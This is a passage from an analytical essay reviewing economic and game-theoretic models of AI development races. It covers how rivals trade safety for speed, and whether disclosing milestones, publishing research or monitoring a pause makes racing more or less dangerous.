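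Without the cliff, a developer considering a cut in safety has to weigh a lower chance of a safe result against a higher chance of winning. The post derives that the cut is worthwhile only if the percentage fall in the chance of a safe result, divided by the percentage rise in the chance of winning, is less than the share of expected value the developer would lose if its rival won instead. Suppose two developers are equally safe and enmity is 0.5, so that each would lose half the value if the other won. A cut that lowers one developer's chance of a safe result by 5 percent is then worthwhile only if it raises that developer's chance of winning by more than 10 percent, for example from 50 percent to over 55 percent.

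The rule also suggests that developers could benefit from learning how careful their rivals are. With enmity of 0.5, a developer has no reason to cut safety if its rival is more than twice as safe, because it would do better to let the rival win. Milestone notices do not provide this information, but published safety frameworks and audits might if rivals believed them.

According to the post, uncertainty about a rival's capability has much the same effect as uncertainty about who will win. A team that cannot see its rival's score does not know where the cliff is. This helps explain why secrecy looks protective in the original model, and it suggests that secrecy would add less protection in a race that was already unpredictable. A reader who had summarized the post for a newsletter argued in a comment that such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and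 a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. The reader concluded that more information would probably not be a problem.

The cliff also distorts the private case, which makes publicity look better than it should in some races. As enmity approaches zero, the formula for two teams with private information gives a risk of 1 − 2μ/3 when μ is below 1. At μ = 0.5 that is 67 percent, even though the teams hardly care who wins. Their scores are so close that a team can overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety slightly. The benefit of publicity in the fourth row of the table may come partly from this bunching.

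### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the cliff with a slope. Their model has two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, with the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity as before. The better performer is now only more likely to win. If a state's performance is k = c − s, its chance of beating a rival with performance k′ is

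1 / (1 + exp(−m(k − k′))).

Economists call this a logistic contest function. The number m is the race's decisiveness, which measures how likely a small lead in performance is to win. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

When one of two evenly matched competitors accepts an extra 10 percentage points of disaster risk, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent if m = 6, and to 88 percent if m = 20.

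Publicity has two opposing effects in this model. Competitors may discover that they are far apart, in which case the leader can afford to be careful. Or they may discover that they are close, and both cut safety to gain an edge. Solving the model's equations for m = 6 and enmity of 0.9 shows how different these outcomes are:

- If the two are exactly tied, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), which is 0.37. The risk of disaster is 63 percent.
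- If the leader is ahead by 1, it chooses total safety. The laggard gambles with a safety level of about 0.3, but it wins only 15 percent of the time, so the overall risk is about 10 percent.

In the original model, the same two situations give risks of 100 percent and zero. Luck lowers the risk in a close race, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, but raises it somewhat in a lopsided race, because a reckless rival that is behind sometimes wins.

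Whether public information helps overall depends on decisiveness (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk for μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. When m is close to zero, competitors take no risks in any of the three situations. As m rises, private information is the most dangerous until m reaches about 6, above which public information is more dangerous.

This is because competitors who know they are close gain less by undercutting each other when decisiveness falls, so both quickly restore their precautions. A weak competitor that cannot see its rival's capabilities responds more slowly. It still suspects that it is behind and keeps taking risks to compensate.

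Even above m = 6, the plotted case only weakly supports secrecy. For these values of μ and enmity, the original formulas, which describe unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether information is private or public. Any extra danger from public information must therefore shrink again as decisiveness becomes extreme. Other values of μ would give a wider gap between the private and public cases.

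In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues state the result more strongly, saying that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. They mention that top AI labs regularly publish capabilities results and still invest in safety, contrary to what the original model predicts. This is consistent with their account, but also with low enmity or with safety work that pays for itself commercially. They warn readers against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

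An extension of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters too, every version of the race becomes more dangerous, with or without public information, because each competitor benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer. This version seems closer to AI, where a company that reaches some capability second can still release an unsafe system.

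### When a visible gap is the danger

In both of these models, discovering a wide capability gap is good for safety, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, that it can be harmful.

The model runs over several periods, and two states can always see each other's level of technical knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. The most powerful version it can build is the riskiest. In one illustration, deploying that version carries an 11 percent chance of disaster, while a version one step behind the state's knowledge carries only a 1 percent chance. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe.

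A laggard with little knowledge has no safer option, because it barely understands the only version it can build, and the leader may win if it waits. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the same level of technology with a much better understanding, so catching up can reduce the risk.

A gap between rivals is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high, so that losing is very bad, and the laggard's less advanced technology has a good chance of settling the contest. Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the other risks, the result depends on the product of these two quantities. A gap is more dangerous if the product is above some threshold. Below it, the laggard stays out of the contest until it catches up, and a tie is more dangerous. If the product is very small, nobody takes any risk.

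Knowledge is always public in this model, so it does not directly compare secrecy with disclosure, but it does suggest how a disclosure could backfire. A developer that believed it was level with its rivals might be content to test its system properly. If a milestone notice then showed that the developer was well behind but still had a chance, it might release the system early.

The working paper also considers a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. That might bring bitter rivals to the same level of knowledge and make them more careful. It might also enable laggards that were too weak to compete to do so. Both effects come from the spread of know-how, so they apply more to disclosure of methods than to notices of a developer's status alone.

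Publishing safety techniques can also raise the total risk of disaster. In an example with enmity of 0.3, the laggard deploys its most powerful version if the chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent, and otherwise waits. A safety improvement that cut this chance from 18 to 16 percent would lead the laggard to deploy, which would raise the total risk. Large enough improvements would lower it again.

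A newer model also finds that a visible gap can tempt the state that is behind to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The model uses a logistic contest like the one above, and both states know the gap in capability.

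Suppose that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, that the loser gets nothing, and that decisiveness is 10. By the model's formulas, evenly matched states can then end up in either a mutual pause or a mutual race, because neither gains by switching alone. The risk of catastrophe is zero if they trust each other enough to pause and 15 percent if they race.

If one state is known to be ahead by 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The risk of catastrophe is then just under 6 percent, which is lower than if both states race and higher than if both pause. Whether revealing the gap does harm therefore depends on what the two states would have done if they had thought they were level.

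Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the size of the gap would make a mutual pause easier to sustain, in line with the original model. They have not tested this, and their model has no version in which the gap is hidden.

### What one would need to know about AI

Choosing between these results first requires knowing how decisive the competition in AI is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the Emery-Xu model, links this to how progress happens. If developers can reach transformative AI by training known kinds of model with more computing power, a small lead may be decisive, and in the model it is safer to let them hide their performance. Publicity is safer if success depends on searching through many uncertain ideas, because a developer that is behind may get lucky.

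The paper also predicts that races will become more decisive in their final stages. This is a problem for laws on research automation, because the milestones of most interest to the public come late. If AI that does research lets a company turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, a notice about such AI would appear when publicity is most dangerous in these models. An early notice, such as one about the size of a training run, would be less of a concern. Researchers could look for evidence in how often trailing developers have overtaken leaders, and in how much market share or investment companies have lost by delaying a release.

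Enmity is harder to measure, partly because the word is misleading. In these models it compares what a developer loses if a rival wins safely with what it loses in a disaster. In the example above, where catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good and the loser gets nothing, enmity is one third. Someone who thinks a disaster would kill everyone should therefore have very low enmity, however much they dislike their competitors. A manager who cares only about the company's survival might have enmity close to 1, because bankruptcy and catastrophe would both end it. Executives' public statements about extinction risk suggest low enmity, but their decisions may reflect pressure from investors who see things differently.

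The actual distance between developers matters as much as either of these numbers. The percentages in the original model and the Emery-Xu model are averages over every possible gap, while a disclosure law would reveal one particular gap. If the leading companies are nearly level and don't know it, the law would give them the most dangerous kind of news in both models, even if publicity is safer on average. If they already assume they are level, the news would change little. For a company further back, the effect would depend on whether it could release something powerful enough to win, or to cause a disaster, before it had caught up.

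## Models in which rivals watch each other over time

The competitors in the previous section's models choose once and cannot react to each other. Real companies keep making decisions, and each can change its plans when it learns what a rival has done. This gives a company another reason to hold back, because its rivals may notice if it speeds up and then speed up too.

Suppose two companies each earn 10 a month while both develop AI slowly. A company that races alone earns 15. If both race, each earns only 6, because an accident could ruin them both. Compared with both staying slow, a company that starts racing gains 5 for every month its rival fails to notice, then loses 4 for every month they both race. If the rival notices after one month, mutual racing wipes out the gain within six weeks. If the rival takes a year to notice, the company has gained 60, and it takes 15 months of mutual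 racing to wipe that out.

In models like this, secrecy makes racing more attractive, because a company can build a lead before anyone responds.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

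There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster occurs, may grow as the leader's capability gets further ahead of safety. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up.

Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Pacing means both firms advance at speed g, the same speed at which safety advances, and run no risk.

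If the hazard above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine what the firms do:

- **Only racing.** If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), each firm earns more when both race than when both pace. The extra growth is worth the danger to them, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing.
- **Racing or pacing.** Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race regardless.
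- **Only pacing.** If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Perpetual racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing all along. Slowing down earns the leader more than racing all along if the rival will join it in pacing once they are level.

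Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, since the follower keeps racing until it has caught up. Pacing also has to start before capabilities are far above the safety threshold. Past that point, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and expose it to danger for too long.

### How hidden progress undermines pacing

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L, between reaching a capability internally and deploying it. Until a capability is deployed, the rival cannot see it, and it creates neither profit nor risk. Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview before announcing it is a real example of such a lag.

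The firms start level, and each knows that the other has been pacing. Each keeps pacing until it sees something inconsistent with the other doing the same, then races forever. A firm that starts racing first can do so unnoticed for a time L, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival never closes this gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag L is. Between the two cutoffs, they can sustain it only if L is no longer than a critical value, L*. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any lag.

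Take α = 1, β = 0.5, g = 0.5, r = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4. The cutoffs are then 0.25 and 0.5, so the hazard is in the middle region. The calculation compares two values, both measured as multiples of a firm's current profit rate:

- **Pacing.** Profits grow at rate g(α − β) = 0.25 and the firm discounts them at rate 1, so pacing forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33.
- **Breaking away.** While the rival is still pacing, the firm's profits grow at rate α − βg = 0.75. After allowing for discounting and the risk of disaster, their value shrinks at rate 1 + 0.4 − 0.75 = 0.65. Once the rival notices and races too, it shrinks at rate 0.9. Adding up the two phases gives 1.54 − 0.43 × exp(−0.65L).

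If the rival notices at once, breaking away is worth only 1.11, and the firm prefers to pace. If the rival never notices, breaking away is worth 1.54. The two options are equally good at L*, which is about 1.13. A firm that breaks away at that lag gains a lasting lead of about 0.56, which makes its profits roughly a third higher than in a race between equals.

The critical lag changes quickly with the hazard. Keeping the other numbers fixed, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give:

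| Hazard | Chance of disaster per unit of time above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | None; pacing fails at every lag |
| 0.30 | 26% | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 30% | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | 36% | 1.96 |
| 0.50 or more | 39% or more | Any lag |

The lags are in model time, not months or years. If one unit were a year, the firms in this example would value a dollar of next year's profit at only 37 cents today. The numbers illustrate the mechanism, but a regulator cannot use them to set how quickly companies need to report.

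Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research from inside. Whether firms can sustain pacing would then depend on the reporting delay instead of the deployment lag. In the example with a hazard of 0.4, firms that deploy new capabilities after 2 units of time could not sustain pacing, but they could if rivals learned of those capabilities within 1 unit.

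Status disclosure is enough for this purpose, because a firm only needs to know how far its rival has got. But the firm has to receive that information. The confidential reports that state laws require on internal models would not shorten the lag unless the government acted on them in the firm's place.

### What transparency cannot do in this model

Both firms racing remains an equilibrium no matter how short the lag is. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless has no reason to hold back, and seeing the rival's progress sooner only confirms what it expected. Transparency makes pacing possible for firms that already expect each other to pace, but it does not end a race that is under way. Something else, such as an agreement, would have to change the firms' expectations.

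Transparency also makes no difference outside the middle region. If companies think the danger is small compared with the profits from faster progress, they will race even when they can see each other's progress. In the model, disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

The model also assumes that there are only two firms and that they agree on how dangerous the technology is and where the safety threshold lies. Real companies disagree about both, so one might consider a step safe when the other considers it a breakaway. The version with a lag treats undeployed systems as harmless, but AI that a company uses only internally can also cause damage.

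The longest tolerable lag may also shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed development, the faster it would catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it resumed two years later.

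The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. In the example, this holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Here too, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race. More monitoring is needed when the rivals are closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

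### When firms need to see a rival stop

To pace together, each firm has to see whether its rival has sped up. To end the race, each has to see whether its rival has stopped, which is harder. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. In this model, developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning profits from what they have built. A firm that stops alone falls behind its rival, whose work continues to endanger them both.

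If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race at or below the capability at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would advance no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

The result changes when news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although they do stop in other equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with a constant hazard of 1, r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, endless racing can be an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

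This requirement is lenient, because a continuing race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. If the average delay is 15 units, a firm that stops first has only about a 1 in 16 chance that its rival notices before disaster strikes. Stopping is still as good as racing on, because these patient firms value a safe future very highly. The longest acceptable delay is inversely proportional to r, so it would be 1.5 units for firms ten times as impatient.

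Faster news guarantees that the firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh describe the result as a war of attrition, in which both continue past the point where they would have stopped with instant news. The average overshoot is of the same order as the average delay in news.

Faster news can make things worse if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. It benefits a firm that stops first, because a willing rival will follow sooner, but it also benefits a firm that waits for proof before stopping, because the proof arrives sooner. The two firms can stop at the same time only if neither is tempted to wait.

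Suppose, in the same example, that each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at 8 percent. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms may either stop together at once or race forever. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race forever in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if news takes less than about 0.56 units. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore destroy the cooperation it was meant to support. In this example, however, this happens only if each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7 and 12 percent, so it is mainly a concern where trust is very low.

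Milestone notices fit the pacing model better than this one, since they cannot show that a company has stopped. A company that moved faster than an agreed pace would reach the next milestone early, and its notice would show that. But if milestones were far apart, a company could speed up unseen for a long time before it reached the next one.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping is irreversible, since rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be very costly. An AI company that only paused its training runs could restart much more easily. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could help companies stop earlier, but it could also prolong the race.

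### Publishing every finding at once

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a much more radical kind of openness, in which companies publish everything they discover about making AI more capable. The model follows several AI labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

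Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. More capability research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

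Three racing labs finish in 18 months, but they take 69 months under a common rule that sets one research share to maximize their combined value.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no advantage in finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
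| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The gap arises because a racing lab requires a much larger safety benefit to accept a delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of receiving their profits later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own research creates, and 7.5 because a delay would help its rivals win the prize.

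If every lab instantly publishes all its capability findings, both additions disappear. No lab can get ahead by doing more research, because all the labs share one frontier. Each lab also faces the full risk that it adds, because its research makes every lab's systems more capable and more dangerous. The labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

This result concerns the disclosure of methods. A notice of a lab's status would leave its findings private, so the lab could still get ahead and would still ignore most of the danger it created. The model cannot show whether such notices would help or harm, because its labs choose one research share for the whole period and never react to news. The race unfolds over time, but the labs do not watch each other as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do.

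Gan explains why real releases would fall short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. Labs can also hold back some of their research, which gives them a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can also read what domestic labs publish, which Gan's model leaves out.

Partial publication might therefore be worse than either extreme. If a lab released enough to help its rivals catch up but kept its best methods, the rivals would move faster and the contest for the prize would continue. Gan does not model that case. The model's labs also lose no revenue by giving away their findings, whereas a real company's investors might expect it to profit from them.

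### How much Gan's numbers depend on assumptions

Gan takes two of the model's inputs, the 18-month race and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research. The model calculates only the slower outcomes, and Gan presents all the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

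The results vary considerably with the inputs. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the common rule allows 0.72 percent of computing for capability research, and by Gan's formulas the takeoff period lasts about 48 months instead of 69. If the original race takes 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84. Making the competition for the prize half as sensitive to timing lengthens the three-lab race from 18 months to 29.4, while doubling the sensitivity shortens it to 14.6.

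If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, no level of competition produces the race that the scenario assumes. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not specific to a full-speed race, which is presumably more dangerous, but they show that many experts might reject the scenario's starting point.

The calculation also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold, which is why labs could finish even if they used only 0.06 percent of it for capability research. If growth slowed, the common rule would come closer to an indefinite pause.

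In all the cases Gan reports, labs that compete for the prize move faster than they would under a common rule. The size of the difference, and the share of it that comes from the prize, depend on the assumed level of danger.

### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, if just one of the three labs cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent of computing to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If a lab makes only a small cut, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and speed up when it is small.

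This is less encouraging than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' one-time model, in which rivals match one firm's credible commitment to caution. Matching it can leave every firm better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, proof that a rival is holding back can also encourage a lab to go faster.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Because the accord sets no limit on speed, it does not slow the race in the model. Its audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of computing it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing. With the same share for safety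 under a common rule, the risk would be about 4 percent.

If the audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would again respond by racing faster, which would cancel about a quarter to a third of the gain. The model does not measure how well the audits would work. It also leaves out anything the companies learn about each other at their regular meetings, which would matter more in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

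### Why the one-time models reach a different result

Capability means different things in the two kinds of model. In the original model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it is a random number that a team cannot change, so revealing it shows rivals how capable the team is but not how it has behaved. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, capability results from a firm's past decisions, so a rival that sees it can tell whether the firm has kept to the agreed pace.

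The models differ most when two competitors are level and know it. In the original one-time model, this is the worst case, and safety falls to zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms start level and can pace their development together, because neither can pull ahead without provoking a response.

Rivals can retaliate this way only if the competition continues after someone breaks away. The one-time models end when one side wins, which leaves no later period for retaliation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep competing until disaster strikes. If AI has a finish line that a company could cross before its rivals reacted, as research automation might allow, the threat of a race would not deter companies from breaking away.

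The models also differ in how racing causes harm. The one-time models, including that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, assume that safety trades off against performance, so a developer alarmed by a rival's progress cuts safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, safety improves at a fixed speed, and danger arises when capabilities get ahead of it. Gan fixes the share of computing that labs spend on safety, so extra capability research uses computing that would otherwise serve customers. Neither of these last two models can show whether a milestone notice would lead a company to drop a month of testing, which is the final step in the argument against disclosure.

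The first notices under a disclosure law would reveal positions that rivals had been unsure of, as in the one-time models, and later notices would show who was speeding up, as in the models in this section. No model of either kind starts with rivals that are unsure of each other's position and then lets them watch each other over time, so none can show how the early shock would compare with later restraint. Any later benefit would depend on whether companies already wanted to pace themselves and expected their rivals to do the same.

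## Models of when to announce partial progress

Economists who study research contests model milestones directly, often by dividing a project into two stages. A competitor that completes the first stage is ahead but has not yet won, and the economists study what happens if its rivals find out. Much of this work concerns prizes and patents, where the aim is usually faster progress. Most of the models include effort but not safety, so they can show whether an announcement makes competitors work harder, but not whether it makes them less careful.

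### Discouragement and encouragement

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors who must complete stage A and then stage B. At the start, nobody knows whether stage A is possible. If it is, a competitor working at full effort completes it at an average rate λ, and completes stage B at rate μ. Full effort costs c per unit of time, and everyone discounts the future at rate r. The first to complete stage B wins a prize, R. A contest designer sees when someone completes stage A and decides when to announce it.

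The announcement gives the competitor that is behind a reason to keep working, because it proves that stage A is possible, and a reason to quit, because it shows that the rival is closer to the prize. Bimpikis and colleagues call these the encouragement effect and the competition effect.

Once everyone knows that stage A is possible, the leader keeps working if R is at least c/μ. The laggard, which still has two stages to complete, keeps working only if

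R ≥ (c/μ) × (1 + (2μ + r)/λ).

Suppose r is 0.1 a year, stage A takes six months on average and stage B two years. The leader continues if the prize is worth at least 2 years of research costs, and the laggard if it is worth at least 3.1 years. If stage A instead takes two years and stage B six months, the leader needs a prize worth only half a year of costs, but the laggard needs one worth 4.6 years. An announcement near the end of a project is therefore more likely to make rivals give up than one near the start.

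Emery and colleagues' argument about decisiveness suggested the opposite, that late notices are the most dangerous. In the one-time models, a laggard can narrow the gap by taking more risk, whereas in this model it can only work, and its speed has an upper limit.

Because of that limit, encouragement can keep a competitor in the contest but cannot make it go faster than before. A company that was already working at full capacity and never considered quitting would not react to the news, and the leading AI developers may be in that position. Encouragement also requires some doubt about whether the goal is possible. The first credible notice that AI does most of a company's research might remove much of that doubt, but the fourth would remove very little.

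### When silence followed by disclosure works best

If a designer always announces progress immediately, competitors also learn something when there is no announcement. Suppose a competitor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that stage A is possible, and that if so it should take a year on average. After failing for a year, it lowers that estimate to 27 percent. If it also knows that its rival has failed for a year, the estimate falls to 12 percent. Immediate disclosure therefore makes competitors abandon an unreached goal sooner.

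Bimpikis and colleagues compare constant reporting with complete secrecy, keeping the expected prize money the same and making the final prize large enough that a laggard would stay in. Someone is more likely to finish the project under secrecy, but successful projects finish sooner under constant reporting because the laggard learns that stage A is possible and keeps competing.

A silent period combines these advantages. The designer announces nothing about stage A until a fixed date, then reveals whether anyone has completed it. Until then, competitors keep working because they have less reason to lose hope. On that date, they learn either that stage A is possible, and both continue, or that nobody has completed it, and both quit. With a well-chosen date, a silent period is always better for the designer than constant reporting. It is also better than complete secrecy if stage A is doubtful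 enough and stage B takes much longer.

Silent periods can help even when everyone knows the goal is possible. If the prize is too small to keep a trailing competitor in the race, constant reporting makes that competitor quit as soon as its rival completes stage A. Under secrecy, each competitor increasingly suspects that it is behind and eventually reduces its effort. When a periodic announcement shows that nobody has completed the stage, the suspicion disappears and both return to full effort.

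The designer in this model wants the project finished, but a regulator worried about racing might prefer competitors to slow down or quit, and so could rank the policies in the opposite order. For example, quarterly public reports resemble the design that gets the most work out of competitors, but only if the interval suits the project.

The advantage of silence also depends on the race having an intermediate stage. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) models a contest for a single breakthrough that may not be feasible. If the winner takes the whole prize, announcing any success immediately gives the best chance of innovation, although changing the disclosure policy and how the prize is divided together can do better. Moscarini and Squintani also find that secrecy slows research, because pessimistic firms leave the race too early.

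*Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, by Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, tested the two-stage model in the laboratory and found no evidence of encouragement. Players who learned that they were behind tended to quit, even when the news also showed that the first stage was possible. Discouragement may therefore be the stronger effect, at least among people who are competing for small prizes and can easily quit.

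### How rivals change their behavior

A discouraged laggard may still be a threat. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a new one that would speed up development. Suppose developing the product takes 24 months on average with the old technology, while the new one takes 12 months to discover and another 6 to turn into a product. Both firms start by looking for the new technology.

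If one firm discovers the new technology and its rival hears the news, the rival has about a 17 percent chance of winning by continuing its research and a 20 percent chance by dropping it and rushing out a product with the old technology, so it switches. If the discovery had stayed secret, the rival would have had no news to react to. By Kim and Poggi's formulas, this switch happens when the new technology takes between 9 and 14.4 months to discover. If discovery is faster, firms keep researching whatever their rivals do, and if it is slower, they never start.

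In Kim and Poggi's model, firms react to a status disclosure in a way that resembles cutting corners. A company developing a safer kind of AI might likewise abandon it and release what it has. However, the old technology in the model is only slower, not more dangerous, so the model does not show this danger.

News of a chaser's progress can also spur the leader. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025) models a contest with a fixed deadline. The leader already has one of the two breakthroughs it needs but tends to procrastinate, while the chaser has neither but plans consistently. The organizer either announces the chaser's first breakthrough immediately or announces only the final result.

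If the organizer announces the chaser's breakthrough, the leader starts working earlier than it would under secrecy. If the organizer has promised to announce a breakthrough and has not yet done so, the leader can safely wait longer. In Chen and Liu's numerical results, disclosure makes the leader start earlier overall unless the deadline is short. Disclosure also gives the chaser less reason to seek a breakthrough, because it expects the announcement to prompt the leader to start working. The chaser keeps trying at least as long under secrecy as under disclosure.

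A milestone notice from a trailing AI company could similarly alarm a complacent leader and make the trailing company's effort less worthwhile. But this pattern requires a fixed deadline, which AI development lacks, and the leading developers show little sign of procrastinating.

Both of these models concern what competitors do after a breakthrough. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) shows that a disclosure rule can also raise effort beforehand. In its model, competitors choose their effort one after another, and the organizer decides when to publish the total so far. Competitors whose effort will become public work harder to discourage those who choose later. The later competitors cut back, but by less than the earlier ones add, so each additional disclosure increases total effort.

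In a standard example, three competitors compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. If they all choose without seeing each other's effort, their efforts total 0.67. If the other two see the first competitor's effort before choosing theirs, the first competitor raises its effort from 0.22 to 0.375, and the total rises to 0.75. If the organizer publishes each competitor's effort before the next one chooses, the total is 0.79.

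Hinnosaar's result applies best to reports of committed resources, such as the size of a training run. A developer that knows it must publish this figure might choose a larger run to deter rivals. Competitors in the model choose only once, so the incentive is weaker if rivals expect the developer to change its plans later.

### When developers prefer to keep quiet

So far, an organizer has controlled the news, but without a legal duty to disclose, developers decide for themselves what to announce. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a first stage that may be impossible, where each can quit at any time. A firm that solves the stage can publish the solution and claim a reward for it, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. If the firm keeps the solution secret, it works on the second stage alone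 but risks having to share the first reward.

In equilibrium, what a firm does depends on when it succeeds:

- If it succeeds early, it publishes. Its rival would not quit for a long time, so waiting gains little and puts the reward at risk.
- If it succeeds later, it says nothing. Its rival has had a long run of failure and may soon conclude that the stage is impossible.
- If it has still not succeeded after a certain time, it quits.

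In earlier models, one firm's success always helps its rival, but Song and Zhao point out that this depends on the rival hearing about it. A disclosure law would ensure that rivals hear. It would have the most effect on late successes, when the news would reach rivals that were close to giving up. In this model, publishing a success also gives rivals the method. A notice that reported only the success would help them less, but proof that the stage can be completed might be enough to keep them working.

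Similarly, in Bimpikis and colleagues' model, a leader wants to announce its progress when everyone knows that the goal is possible and the news would make its rival quit. When feasibility is in doubt and the news would keep the rival competing, the designer has to pay an intermediate award large enough to get the leader to report.

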